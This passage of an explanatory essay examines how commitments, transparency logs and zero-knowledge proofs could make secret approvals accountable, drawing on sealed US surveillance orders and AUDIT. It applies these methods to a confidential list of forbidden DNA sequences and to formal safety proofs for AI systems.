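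A regulator separate from the authority should want to object to a missing hazard, unless the industry has captured the regulator. But unlike Bob's phone, the regulator does not start with the right answer, so its specialists have to read the list and judge whether it is adequate. Their time is expensive, while Bob's app can compare two keys every hour at almost no cost.

The regulator could get closer to Bob's position by reviewing one list thoroughly and keeping a copy. From then on, its software would check each epoch for a new commitment. Whenever one appeared, the authority would have to supply the new list and its salt, and the specialists would need to read only the changes. This would work only if the law gave the regulator access to the secret list and required the authority to answer the regulator's objections. Any mistake in the first review would also persist, since nobody would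 look again at the unchanged part.

A virologist who checks that a reported sequence is still on the list is closer to a key's owner, and a VRF could hide that sequence's entry from everyone else. But a directory that anyone could query would help evaders. Giving Bob's public key to anyone who has his phone number is harmless, but an evader who gets a proof that a sequence is absent learns that the machine will accept it. The authority would therefore have to restrict its answers about a sequence to the person who reported it, and outsiders could not use the directory to look for missing sequences.

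Exemptions fit the model better, because a university's biosafety officer can recognise one that nobody there requested. If the directory had a position for each laboratory, the officer could look up the university's laboratories every day and receive either their current exemptions or a proof that they have none. The VRF would keep competitors from learning which laboratories had exemptions, as long as the authority answered queries about a laboratory only when they came from that laboratory.

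The directory would still reveal how many entries it contained unless the authority added dummy entries. These would help protect trade secrets but would prevent a parliamentary committee from counting exemptions, so the authority could have an independent auditor count the real entries and publish the total once a year.

Even with exemptions, the owner objects only to entries it did not want. In a messaging directory, a false key harms the person whose name is on it, but an improper exemption may benefit the laboratory, which may have lobbied or bribed an official to get it. A laboratory that found the exemption it had asked for would have no reason to complain.

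## Sealed court orders: what a log can show about the secrets it holds

When American investigators want someone's emails or phone records from a technology company, they apply to a judge without telling that person. A judge who approves the order usually seals it, which keeps it out of the public record, and may also forbid the company to tell its customer. As a result, the target of an improper order, who has good reason to object to it, usually never learns that it exists. Of the secret approvals that researchers have studied in detail, these orders most resemble confidential safety approvals.

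How much the judge has to check depends on the order. *In the Matter of the Application of Jason Leopold* (Garland, 2020), an appeals court ruling on access to such records, describes three kinds of order. Investigators need probable cause for a warrant to read stored emails. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an investigation for an order to get account records. For a pen register, which captures whom a person calls or emails but not what they say, a government lawyer only has to certify that the information is relevant, and the judge must then approve the order.

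### Judge Smith's cover sheet

Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge in Houston who handled such applications, made three complaints about the system in *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered* (2012). One was that temporary seals become permanent. Houston's magistrate judges sealed 3,886 surveillance orders "until further order of the court" between 1995 and 2007. In 2008, 99.8% of them were still sealed, long after the investigations had closed, because the judges had set no expiry date and had no occasion to reopen the files. Smith began limiting his own seals to 180 days, with extensions on request. He told the criminal justice blog Grits for Breakfast (2013) that very few orders, if any, had needed secrecy for more than a year.

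Smith also complained that almost nobody appeals. The target doesn't know about the order. The company could object, but it is reimbursed for most of its costs, and the privacy at stake is not its own. The government can appeal when a judge refuses an order, but a defeat might set a precedent, and another judge in the district may well approve the next application. Appeals courts therefore rarely interpret the law. None had ruled on the legal standard for tracking mobile phones until 2010, although magistrate judges were issuing tens of thousands of tracking orders a year.

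Smith's remaining complaint was that neither Congress nor the public knew how much surveillance was taking place. He estimated that federal magistrate judges issued more than 30,000 electronic surveillance orders in 2006. He combined a national study of sealed cases with court records from Houston, New Jersey and southern Florida, and assumed that 60% of sealed orders everywhere were for electronic surveillance, as they were in Houston. The estimate is rough, but it was over thirty times the annual caseload of the secret court that handles foreign intelligence surveillance.

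Smith proposed that prosecutors fill in a one-page cover sheet for each application, and that the court publish the sheet even if it sealed everything else. Most of the sheet's eight fields have an equivalent for a list of forbidden DNA sequences.

| Field on Smith's cover sheet | Possible equivalent for a DNA list |
|---|---|
| Agency that applied | Organisation that drafted the list |
| Law it relied on | Rule under which the authority approved the list |
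| Type of order | New list, revision or exemption |
| Type of crime | Class of hazard, such as viruses or toxins |
| Company that receives the order | Synthesiser models that must use the list |
| Whether the agency wants a seal, and for how long | Date on which the authority must open the commitment |
| Whether it wants to delay telling the target, and for how long | When the authority will tell affected customers |
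| Earlier or related cases | List that this one replaces |

### What AUDIT records

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, built on Smith's idea with a system called AUDIT. Judges, investigating agencies and companies all post to one public log. Suppose the FBI wants a company's records on the owner of a certain email address:

1. The judge approves the order and posts a commitment to it. Beside the commitment stands the date on which the seal expires, with as much of the cover sheet as the court is willing to publish.
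2. The FBI sends its request to the company and posts a commitment to the request. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the request matches the order without revealing either.
3. The company checks the judge's digital signature and compares the request with the FBI's commitment. It then hands over the data, and posts a commitment to the data with a proof that the order covered it.

Each entry can point back to the one that authorised it:

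```
judge                  FBI                       company

commit(order)   <---   commit(request)    <---   commit(data)
seal expiry date       proof of match            proof of match
```

To prove the match, the judge and the FBI each commit to the email address. The FBI then proves that it knows openings of both commitments and that both contain the same address. For this it needs the random value used in the judge's commitment, so the judge writes that value into the sealed order instead of publishing it.

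When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court for the order and check it against the commitment, so outsiders no longer depend on the judge to remember the file. AUDIT would also make forgery harder, because a forger would need the judge's secret signing key and a matching log entry from a judge. Frankle and colleagues cite a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016 and accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

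A request can match the address in the order and still exceed the order in other ways. For example, the judge might have allowed one week of records and the FBI might have asked for a year. The prototype can prove that whoever posted a commitment can open it, that two commitments have the same content, or that one commitment matches some member of a group. Frankle and colleagues expect that other comparisons could replace equality, but they did not build a proof that the data falls within the order.

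In tests on messages of 16 to 1,232 bytes, each proof took up 287 bytes. On a computer with 16 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory, creating a proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking a match between two commitments took a few milliseconds. These delays hardly matter in a process that often takes hours or days of paperwork.

AUDIT assumes that agencies and companies may cheat but that courts follow the rules, even if they forget to lift their seals. The DNA authority has the judge's role, and it is the party that outsiders most want to check. The authority could therefore adopt AUDIT's expiry dates, but outsiders should not assume, as AUDIT does, that every approval reaches the log. AUDIT is a better fit for exemptions. A laboratory ordering a forbidden sequence could prove to the synthesis company that the order matches a logged exemption, and the company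 could refuse to make the sequence without that proof.

### Adding up figures that nobody may see

Anyone could compile statistics from published cover sheets. If the sheets reveal too much, AUDIT can instead produce the totals by secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result from their private figures without revealing them to each other.

Suppose judges A, B and C issued 7, 0 and 12 orders for data from Google. Each judge splits their own number into three shares and sends one to each of three appeals courts, X, Y and Z. Everyone keeps only the last two digits of any sum. Judge A picks 41 and 88 at random, then chooses 78 so that the three shares add up to 207, which becomes 07. The other judges do the same, and each court adds up the shares it receives.

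| | Court X | Court Y | Court Z | Last two digits of the row's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 41 | 88 | 78 | 07 |
| Judge B | 63 | 15 | 22 | 00 |
| Judge C | 90 | 54 | 68 | 12 |
| Court's sum | 94 | 57 | 68 | 19 |

The courts publish 94, 57 and 68, which add up to 219, so the total is 19 orders. Court X has seen only 41, 63 and 90, which look random. Even if X and Y pool their shares, they know only that two of judge A's shares add up to 129. Depending on the share that Z holds, judge A could have issued any number of orders from 0 to 99. (Real systems use much larger numbers, so that the total cannot overflow.)

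AUDIT has the twelve regional federal appeals courts compute statistics from judges' figures, which stay secret unless someone compromises all twelve servers. The courts can also count how many judges issued more than ten orders for Google data, but this takes longer because the servers have to compare hidden numbers with ten and exchange several rounds of messages.

Frankle and colleagues simulated the courts on a single computer, with each party as a separate process and random inputs in the hundreds. When every judge took part in the calculation, a total for 300 judges took nearly eight minutes, and the time grew with the square of the number of judges. When twelve courts did the calculation instead, a total for 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. Comparisons with a threshold still took tens of minutes in large tests. The twelve-court timings start after the shares have arrived, and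 a single computer avoids the delays of a real network, but even a much slower system could produce a report twice a year. Using twelve courts also lets each judge send twelve messages and disconnect, whereas the version involving every judge stops if one of them goes offline.

A correct total can still reveal one judge's figure. If judges A and B share their figures, they can subtract them from the total of 19 and learn that judge C issued 12 orders. This is unlikely to matter with about 900 federal judges, but it could if the courts publish separate totals for each crime and district. The calculation also can't detect a false figure entered by a judge. Outsiders could partly check for this by comparing the national total with the number of orders in the log.

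Biosafety officers at many institutions could use the method to publish the total number of exemptions they had granted, without revealing any one institution's number. The method wouldn't help a single DNA authority, because it has no other authority's figures to combine with its own.

### What a sealed entry gives away

Commitments hide the text of an order, but a suspect can still learn from its metadata, such as the date and issuer. Suppose a judge in a quiet rural district approves two surveillance orders a year, and one appears in the log a week after police arrest a member of a smuggling gang. The rest of the gang could reasonably suspect that the order targets them and get rid of their phones. A log with no new entries would also help them, because it would suggest that no federal judge had yet approved an order against them.

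A real list shows how much a reader can infer. In 2017, the Seattle newspaper *The Stranger* asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington to unseal its surveillance records. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the prosecutors and the court's clerk eventually agreed to regular public reports. The court's *List of Docket Numbers* for the second half of 2022 gives each application's case number, the judge's initials, the law that the suspect may have broken, the number of accounts, the filing date, and the time of entry to the second.

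On 12 August, the clerk entered four applications within 17 minutes. Each concerned seventeen accounts and the same law on fraud conspiracies, so they probably belonged to one investigation. Another entry names WhatsApp, while the entries around it mention only "target accounts". The list also skips case numbers 127 and 128, and the court did not enter two applications from 9 September until February and May of the following year. An outsider can't tell whether the court withheld the missing cases, never used the numbers or made a mistake. A transparency log would require at least a commitment for every number and would show which entries were late.

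Counting cases can also understate the number of orders. In 2019, the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. released a partly redacted list of sealed cases from Robert Mueller's investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. In the order releasing the list, *In re Request to Make Public List of Investigative Matters*, Howell (2019) notes that the 21 pen register cases contained 49 orders, including extensions. A reader who counted cases would have missed more than half of the orders. A log of seals would also need an entry for each extension, or a seal that the judge had properly extended would look like one that the judge had forgotten.

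There are several ways to make metadata less revealing, but each hides something from the public as well as from suspects.

| Remedy | What it hides | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| Batching (posting a period's entries together) | The exact date of each order | The ability to match an order with an event |
| Delay | Recent orders | The chance to object in time |
| Posting through a larger body | Which judge approved the order | Any sign that one judge approves far more than others |
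| Dummy entries | The number of orders | Reliable counts, unless an auditor publishes them |
| Dropping fields | The crime, agency or company | Statistics that outsiders can compile themselves |
| Proving a link to some order in a group | Which order a request relied on | The ability to see whether an agency has reused an order |

The Washington court issues lists of its orders twice a year, six months behind, so an order may be about a year old before outsiders learn of it. In Smith's experience, hardly any order needed more than a year of secrecy, so this delay protects investigations well. But until a list appears, outsiders have no evidence against anyone who alters the records. The court could solve this by publishing one salted hash every evening that covers all the day's orders, even if there were none. It would reveal the individual entries six months later.

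Frankle and colleagues suggest hiding which judge approved an order by letting the appeals courts post entries on judges' behalf. Alternatively, judges could use a group signature, which proves that a member of a group signed but doesn't reveal which one. Either method would make it harder to investigate one of Smith's concerns, that the government can wait for a more accommodating judge.

Dropping fields cannot hide everything because the log must include the date each seal expires. If every seal lasts 180 days, anyone can count back from that date to the day the judge signed. A court that posts entries in monthly batches should therefore also round expiry dates to the month.

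When an agency proves that its request matches some order in a group, a larger group hides the order better but may cover a longer period. Frankle and colleagues tested groups of up to 1,000 orders, and checking a proof for the largest took about a third of a second. By Smith's estimate, federal magistrate judges issued 1,000 orders about every twelve days in 2006. Houston's judges sealed about 300 a year, so a group of 1,000 from Houston alone would cover more than three years, and an agency could be relying on an order that had long since expired. Drawing the group from the whole country hides the judge better and gives the public a more precise idea of when the order was issued.

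### Dates, counts and version links in a DNA list's log

If a revised list appears the day after a virology paper, an evader could infer which paper alarmed the authority. The authority could not prevent this by delaying the log entry, because the synthesisers refuse any list that is not yet in the log.

A fixed schedule would work better. The authority could log a fresh commitment every day, whether or not the list had changed, and every synthesiser would download the list again. The files would all need to be the same size, or someone who owned a synthesiser could see when the list grew. An evader then couldn't learn anything from the dates or the number of entries, and newly discovered hazards would be added in less than a day. The log would grow by 365 small entries a year.

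The public would lose a warning sign, since a week in March with forty changes would look like any other week. The authority could restore some of that information later if it used Pedersen commitments, which let it prove that two entries contain the same list without opening either. A year later, it would publish this proof for every day the list had not changed. A parliamentary committee could then count the days without a proof and ask about each one. The authority could exaggerate the number of changes by withholding proofs, but it could not prove that a changed list had stayed the same. The committee would not learn how many sequences changed on a given day.

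Posting entries through a larger body helps little when one authority approves every list. The authority could share a log with other regulators and hide which regulator made each entry, but then a committee would not know whose director to summon.

If the authority issues a new list every day, stating that each one replaces the previous day's reveals nothing. These links do reveal something when the authority maintains more than one list, such as a special one for a military laboratory. The authority could hide which list a new one replaces by proving only that it is one of the last hundred. But then two lists could replace the same predecessor, and the authority could keep a strict version and a lenient version side by side without outsiders noticing. Keeping the links visible and hiding the laboratory's name would be better, because the committee would at least know that a separate list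 existed.

### False entries and missing entries

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can ensure that a log matches real-world events. They argue informally that AUDIT encourages honesty because the participants can check each other. If the FBI logs one request and sends the company a different one, the company can see the difference and report it to the judge, and it risks looking complicit if it stays silent.

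This fails if an agency and a company collude to post nothing, or to post false entries that agree with each other. AUDIT proposes that if the data later becomes evidence in a trial, the judge should check that the log contains the right entries.

That safeguard covers only surveillance that leads to a trial, so it misses a prosecutor who spies on a love interest with no intention of using the results in court. Smith describes a freedom of information case in which the Justice Department had to list the prosecutions that followed when it obtained phone location data without showing probable cause. The department found 255 over about seven years, but judges had issued thousands of such orders.

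Collusion over a DNA list would be even harder to expose, because there would usually be no trial. An authority and a synthesiser maker could agree to switch off the check for log entries in certain machines and install an unlogged list. To detect this, inspectors would have to find and test those machines. A laboratory and a synthesis company could also make a forbidden sequence without an exemption and log nothing.

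### What the courts have done instead

No court is known to have adopted AUDIT. When the design came out in 2018, the MIT News article *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* reported that the team was exploring a prototype with individual federal judges. Smith hoped that court administrators would embrace the idea once it became a reality.

Courts have released more information by ordinary means. In 2013, the journalist Jason Leopold asked the Washington court to unseal surveillance records. It released some information but refused further requests because unsealing would take too much work. In 2020, Garland's ruling reversed that decision, holding that the burden can affect how and when a court releases a record, but not whether it does. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal court issues win for public access*, the trial court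 then set up a procedure for releasing redacted records, and the case ended after nearly nine years.

A bill that four senators reintroduced in February 2026 would enact much of Smith's proposal. According to *Section by Section Government Surveillance Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from Senator Ron Wyden's office, courts would have to publish basic facts about every surveillance order, including the type of crime, the agency and the length of any seal. Seals would last at most 180 days at a time, and the government would face a stricter test to renew one after a year. The summary does not mention commitments or a tamper-evident log, so outsiders would have to trust each court to keep its list complete and unaltered.

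After a 2025 breach of the federal courts' electronic filing system, which press reports attributed to Russia, some courts required people to file sealed documents on paper. Court Watch's *Chief Justice Stonewalls Congress on PACER Hack, Senator Says* (2025) found no uniform procedure in the new rules for reviewing whether those documents should stay sealed, which makes it easier for courts to forget them. A court could still log a commitment to each paper order. It would have to keep the original scan, because a second scan of the same page would almost certainly produce a different file, and store that scan and the commitment's random value on a computer with no network connection.

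## Proving that a hidden approval follows a rule

A commitment fixes a secret list of forbidden sequences, but outsiders may also want to know that the list obeys a rule. A zero-knowledge proof can show them that it does without revealing anything else about it. Frankle and colleagues used such proofs to match sealed requests with sealed orders. They note that the statement being proved can be more or less specific, depending on how much the prover is willing to reveal.

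*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of proving that you are old enough to enter a website without revealing your name or even your birthday. Shafi Goldwasser, a co-author, helped invent zero-knowledge proofs in 1985, but they remained mostly theoretical until cryptocurrencies used them.

### What the authority would prove

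A zero-knowledge proof concerns a relation R(x, w) between public data x and hidden data w, called the witness. Suppose a government publishes a minimum list M of sequences that every synthesiser must refuse. The authority has its own longer list L, and has logged a commitment C to it with the salt r. It wants to prove that L contains everything in M:

```
x = (C, M)      public
w = (L, r)      hidden

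R(x, w) holds if  C = H(r ‖ L)  and every sequence in M is also in L
```

Completeness means that an honest proof always passes if the authority's list contains all of M. This is unrelated to whether a log is complete. Soundness means that an authority that doesn't know a suitable list and salt has only a negligible chance of producing a passing proof. Zero knowledge means that whoever checks the proof learns only that the relation holds.

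Soundness must guarantee that the authority knows a suitable witness. Proving only that one exists would be worthless, because a Pedersen commitment can be opened as any list with some random value, so a suitable witness always exists.

For this particular rule, the authority could avoid the extra computation of a zero-knowledge proof by giving each sequence its own salted commitment and opening the ones for the sequences in M, which are public anyway. It needs a zero-knowledge proof when the rule concerns sequences that outsiders may not see. For example, it could prove that list 42 leaves out at most three sequences that were on list 41, or that two of five named biologists signed off on every removal.

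The relation must also account for how the synthesiser interprets the file. If the format allows exemptions, the authority could include every sequence from M in L and mark each one as exempt. The relation above would still hold, but the synthesiser would make all of those sequences.

### A proof small enough to check by hand

The small Pedersen commitment from earlier, C = 16, hides s = 5 and t = 4, with p = 23, q = 11, g = 2 and h = 3. Suppose an inspector wants evidence that the authority can open C, but the authority won't reveal s or t.

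1. The authority picks two random numbers, a = 3 and b = 6. It sends the inspector A = 2^3 × 3^6 = 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23.
2. The inspector picks a random challenge from 0 to 10, say e = 2.
3. The authority works out u = a + e·s = 13 and v = b + e·t = 14, and reduces both modulo 11. It sends u = 2 and v = 3.
4. The inspector checks that 2^u × 3^v equals A × C^e modulo 23. The two sides are 108 and 3,328, and both leave a remainder of 16.

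Anyone who can answer two different challenges for the same A can calculate s and t from the answers. So a cheat who cannot open C can prepare for at most one of the eleven challenges, and has practically no chance with numbers of realistic size. The inspector learns nothing about s and t because the random a and b mask them. The inspector could have made up the exchange alone by choosing e, u and v first and then calculating the A that fits.

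For the same reason, a record of the exchange would convince nobody else. A journalist who found it in a log couldn't tell whether the authority and the inspector had invented it together. The usual solution is the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, in which the authority calculates the challenge e by hashing A together with the public data. The authority then cannot know e before fixing A, no inspector has to take part, and the finished proof can go into the log.

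Checking whether one list contains another takes many more equations than this. Programmers usually write the check in code and use a proving system to convert each step into equations. Cryptographers call the proof a SNARK if it is short and anyone can check it without contacting the prover.

### Secret records under secret laws

The minimum list M was public. Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, deal with the harder case in which the rule is secret as well. After the attacks of September 2001, journalists, scholars and activists had warned that secret law was spreading through all three branches of the US government. Goldwasser and Park propose that an agency commit to both its records and the rules they must obey, and then prove in zero knowledge that the records comply. The relation has this general form:

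```
x = (C_record, C_law)
w = (record, r1, law, r2)

R(x, w) holds if both commitments open correctly and the law accepts the record
```

For the DNA authority, the record would be the list, and the law might be a classified instruction to include every sequence that an intelligence service has linked to a weapons programme. Goldwasser and Park name five properties of their scheme, which would apply to the authority as follows.

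| Property | Meaning for the DNA authority |
|---|---|
| Indelibility | It cannot back-date a list |
| Perfect data privacy | Even unlimited computing power would not reveal the list or the rules from the log |
| Public auditability | Anyone can check that the hidden list follows the hidden rules |
| Accountable deletion | It can destroy a list, but cannot hide that the list existed |
| Succinctness | Proofs stay short even when lists are long |

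If the authority destroys a file and its salt, the commitment stays in the log, but the authority can prove nothing further about that entry. A committee can then ask why it destroyed the file. Goldwasser and Park propose running the scheme on the Ethereum blockchain, with a simpler and weaker version for Bitcoin. In a variant, an organisation must pay fees that depend on its records, such as fines for breaking a rule, without revealing the records.

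Suppose the secret law accepts every record. The authority can commit to that law, log a blank list, and produce a mathematically sound proof that passes every check. The list is useless, but outsiders cannot tell this proof from one based on a strict law.

The authority could add a proof that the hidden law rejects some public example, such as a blank list. That would rule out a law that permits everything, but not one that rejects only blank lists. More examples would rule out more laws, but each would also reveal part of the secret law.

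A hidden law still limits the authority in one way, because the authority cannot quietly relax the rules for a favoured company if every entry refers to the same commitment. Bamberger and colleagues quote a law review article in which Kroll and others argue that commitments and zero-knowledge proofs let the public verify that decisions follow a predetermined policy instead of an official's "arbitrary whim".

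But a predetermined policy can be a bad one. Hicks draws on the legal scholar Diver, who argues that rules enforced by code need to be legitimate when they are designed, because there is little room to reinterpret them afterwards. Diver's conditions include openness about a rule's origin, purpose and operation. The most important is that people can contest the rule, which they can't do if they learn only that a list complies with an unknown law.

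### Secret lists of illegal images

Online services face a similar problem when they search for images of child sexual abuse. A service compares users' pictures with a list of perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints that stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. The list has to stay secret, so users cannot check whether a government has added, for example, a photograph of a protest. In 2021, Apple proposed a system that would find matches in users' iCloud photos without showing users the list or showing Apple their other photos. Critics objected that it put privacy, security and free expression at risk.

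In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) sort technical criticisms of private hash matching into distrust of the hash list and distrust of the software. They designed three protocols that let the public check these systems, which they describe as practical, efficient and compatible with existing designs. They warn that technology alone cannot fully resolve either kind of distrust.

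In the first protocol, outside groups certify that they approve the list. For the DNA list, virology institutes in three countries might each certify the same commitment, and synthesisers could refuse a list that lacked any of the three certificates. An official who removed a sequence would then have to deceive or persuade all three institutes. Of the three protocols, only this one helps show whether the list is good enough, and it does so through the institutes' judgement. The institutes must read the list, which a state may not allow if the list is classified. They could also all miss the same problem.

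The second protocol proves that a particular lawful image is not on the list. A newspaper could use it to reassure readers that the service wasn't searching for one of its photographs. The DNA authority could prove that its list did not contain the gene for insulin, or a competitor's harmless enzyme. To avoid helping evaders, the authority would have to limit such proofs to sequences that specialists already agree are harmless, and an evader shouldn't be able to add to that set.

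The third protocol eventually notifies users whose lawful images matched by mistake. A customer whose order is refused by a synthesiser already knows something is wrong, so notice matters more if the machine silently reports matches to the police. In either case, a later notice would let a laboratory complain and a committee count the mistakes. It would also show which harmless sequences resemble hazards closely enough to trigger a match, which would help someone trying to work out what the list covers.

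The second and third protocols suit image lists because critics fear that a government will add too much to those lists. The protocols don't guard against omissions, and a missing hazard is the greater danger with a DNA list.

### Google's proof about a secret attack

In March 2026, a group led by Google researchers used a zero-knowledge proof so that they could withhold a design they considered dangerous. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and much else, and a large enough quantum computer could break it. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimate that one version of the attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates, which are among the most resource-intensive operations on a quantum computer. They wanted to warn people who still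 had to replace their cryptography, but not teach anyone how to carry out the attack. Publishing the estimate without evidence could itself have damaged confidence in cryptocurrencies.

They therefore published a hash of their quantum circuit and a proof that the circuit stays within stated limits and gives the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. If it were wrong on more than 1% of all inputs, it would pass that many random tests with a probability of at most

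```
0.99^9024  ≈  2^-130
```

The tests have to be random, or the researchers could have picked ones their circuit passed. They used the Fiat–Shamir heuristic to generate the test inputs from the secret circuit. Someone with a faulty circuit could make trivial changes to it to get new tests, but would need about 2^130 attempts to find a set that the circuit passed.

The authority could copy this method to prove that its secret screening software catches at least 99% of the variants in some large public family of hazards. However, the remaining 1% matters far more for screening than for Babbush and colleagues, who can tolerate a quantum attack that fails at most 1% of the time. An evader chooses which sequence to order, and would look for one that the software misses.

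The proof also covers less than the headline estimate. It concerns only a circuit that adds two points on the curve, using at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The full attack repeats this addition 28 times, each time with some table lookups:

```
(2,700,000 + 3 × 2^16) × 28  ≈  81 million gates
```

That calculation rests on published research, which readers have to check in the ordinary way. An authority could similarly present a proof about one component of a safety system, and readers would have to notice which steps in the argument the proof did not cover.

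The program that ran the tests had bugs. According to *microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report on an MIT student project, the security firm Trail of Bits exploited them to create a valid proof for a circuit more efficient than Google's, without having such a circuit. The bugs have since been fixed, and they do not show that the original claim was false. Outsiders could find them because the program's code was public, which is a good reason to require an approval authority to publish its checking code too.

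Babbush and colleagues point out that their type of proof also relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer could forge one. An independently dated log would preserve the value of old proofs, since a machine built in 2040 could not have forged a file that outsiders saved in 2026.

The secret lasted about two months. Craig Gidney, who found the improved circuit, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the French researcher André Schrottenloher read the group's earlier papers and worked out a circuit that needs similar resources and slightly fewer Toffoli gates. One of those papers had described a more efficient way to multiply for a different algorithm, and multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of adding points. An approval authority that published related research could reveal its secrets in the same way.

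Gidney no longer thinks such proofs are the right way to share research. Announcing a secret draws people to look for it, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. A violent attacker can also learn from the proof whom to threaten. Gidney concludes that researchers should publish openly. That advice fits a result that competent people would soon find anyway better than it fits a list of living pathogens. But the authority should still think hard before proving, for instance, that this year's list contains a hazard missing from every public catalogue, because hostile laboratories would learn that there was something new to find.

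### Checking a safety proof without seeing it

Dalrymple and colleagues want formal proofs for safety-critical AI systems, but publishing one may reveal how the system works. Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues built ZKUNSAT, a tool that lets someone check such a proof without seeing it (*Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge*, 2022).

Verification software often starts by assuming that the system breaks its specification, and writes this assumption as a formula of true-or-false variables. If no combination of values can make the formula true, it is unsatisfiable, and the system is safe in every case that the formula describes. Suppose p means that a synthesiser prints a certain sequence, c that the sequence passed the machine's check, and f that it is forbidden:

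```
1.  ¬p ∨ c       if the machine prints it, it passed the check
2.  ¬c ∨ ¬f      if it passed the check, it is not forbidden
3.  p            the machine prints it
4.  f            it is forbidden

1 and 3 give     c
2 and 4 give     ¬c
c and ¬c give    a contradiction
```

The three steps at the bottom are a resolution proof. Each step takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, removes that variable, and joins what is left into a new clause. A proof about real software can have hundreds of thousands of steps, and those steps reveal the software's logic and the analyst's methods.

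ZKUNSAT turns each clause into a polynomial with one factor for each term. Clause 1 becomes (X − φ(¬p))(X − φ(c)), where φ assigns a number to each term. If all of one clause's terms appear in another, the first clause implies the second, and the first polynomial divides the second. The checker can therefore replace logical steps with multiplications and test each multiplication at a random point while the polynomials stay hidden. The checker learns only the proof's length and its width, the largest number of terms a clause may have.

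Luo and colleagues tested this on device drivers for Linux and Windows, and ZKUNSAT checked every proof in under five minutes. Proofs about programs that calculate with decimal fractions took longer. One with 481,000 steps and a width of 198 took 32 minutes, and another with only 64,000 steps but a width of 2,887 took about three hours. ZKUNSAT ran out of memory on the largest, which had 600,000 steps and a width of 1,047. In a random sample of 814 verification tasks from a standard collection, 804 were no larger than those they had tested.

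Those tasks are small compared with the hardest ones that ordinary software can handle. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest certificates at recent solver competitions are approaching a terabyte. The software that produced Luo and colleagues' formulas also cut off every loop after a fixed number of repetitions, between 6 and 26 in most of the driver tests, so the proof would not cover an error on the next repetition. Because ZKUNSAT is interactive, like the exchange between the authority and the inspector, each outsider would need a session with the authority instead of downloading a proof from the log.

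Later work handles richer statements. *ZKSMT* (Luick, Kolesar and colleagues) extends the approach to formulas that combine true-or-false logic with other mathematical theories. *Towards Practical Zero‑Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the first practical method for formulas that alternate between "for every" and "there exists". A safety specification might need this form to state that, whatever an AI system does, the operator has some way to stop it.

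Many researchers write formal proofs in Lean, a language whose proof checker can also verify software. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier project from Stanford called zkPi, which checks Lean proofs in zero knowledge with a hand-built circuit but supports only part of the language. They tried two alternatives. For microLean, they wrote a checker for a much simpler language. For macroLean, they ran an existing checker for the full language inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated processor that proves it ran a program correctly. They measured both on a proof that n + m = m + n:

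| Method | Time to create the proof | Time to check it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lean, with nothing hidden | – | 2.6 milliseconds | 61 kB |
| microLean | 67 seconds | 576 milliseconds | 3.5 MB |
| macroLean | 16 minutes | 276 milliseconds | 4 kB |

Creating the macroLean proof took about 370,000 times as long as checking the original in Lean. Most of the 16 minutes went to the final step, which makes the result short and hides its contents, and that time would not grow with a longer proof. The step before it took two minutes and would take longer for a longer proof. microLean could not handle even a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. An authority that issues one approval a month could wait 16 minutes, or even several days, but a proof about a real AI system would be vastly longer than one about addition.

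A bug in the hidden checker could let someone prove anything, as Google's case showed. Wang and colleagues formally verified part of a reference version of microLean, but copying it into the zero-knowledge language could still have introduced mistakes. Lean's *ArkLib*, a growing library of machine-checked mathematics about proving systems, should reduce errors in those systems, but even a flawless proving system will prove a badly written statement.

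### Secret systems and secret specifications

How much any of this helps depends on whether the secret is the system, the specification or both.

A company might keep an AI system's design secret but promise that it meets a public specification. Outsiders could then debate the specification and would need a proof only that the system complies with it. *Privacy-preserving SAT Solving* splits this proof into two parts: showing that a hidden formula correctly describes the hidden program, and showing that the formula entails the specification. ZKUNSAT does the second part. Luo and colleagues state that it works directly on secret formulas that someone has committed to, but they leave the first part to future work. Without the first part, the company could commit to a formula that describes a different, safer program.

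For hardware, *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) compares a secret circuit with a reference design. The standard technique uses a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some input makes the two circuits produce different outputs. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the circuits always produce the same outputs for the same inputs.

A synthesiser with published software and a secret list of what it must refuse to make often needs no zero-knowledge proof of safety. The manufacturer can publish an ordinary proof that the machine will refuse everything on any list it is given, and inspectors only have to confirm that it holds the list in the log. This works because the list is data that the software looks up. A secret specification for an AI system might instead contain rules about its behaviour, and no system could satisfy every conceivable set of rules. The authority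 would have to prove that the system complies with the particular rules the authority had committed to. Outsiders would learn that the system obeys some set of rules, and could try to infer them from what it refuses to do.

When the system and the specification are both secret, the permit-everything problem returns in full, since outsiders can inspect neither. The two secrets may also belong to different organisations. An AI company might refuse to show its system to the authority, while the authority refuses to show the company a classified specification. *Privacy-preserving SAT Solving* describes an algorithm that lets two parties jointly solve a formula without revealing their own parts of it. Luo and colleagues observe that this kind of solver is designed to find a combination of values that satisfies the formula. To prove that none exists, it would have to try every combination, and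 one of their driver formulas had more than 150,000 variables.

### Letting a chip run the check

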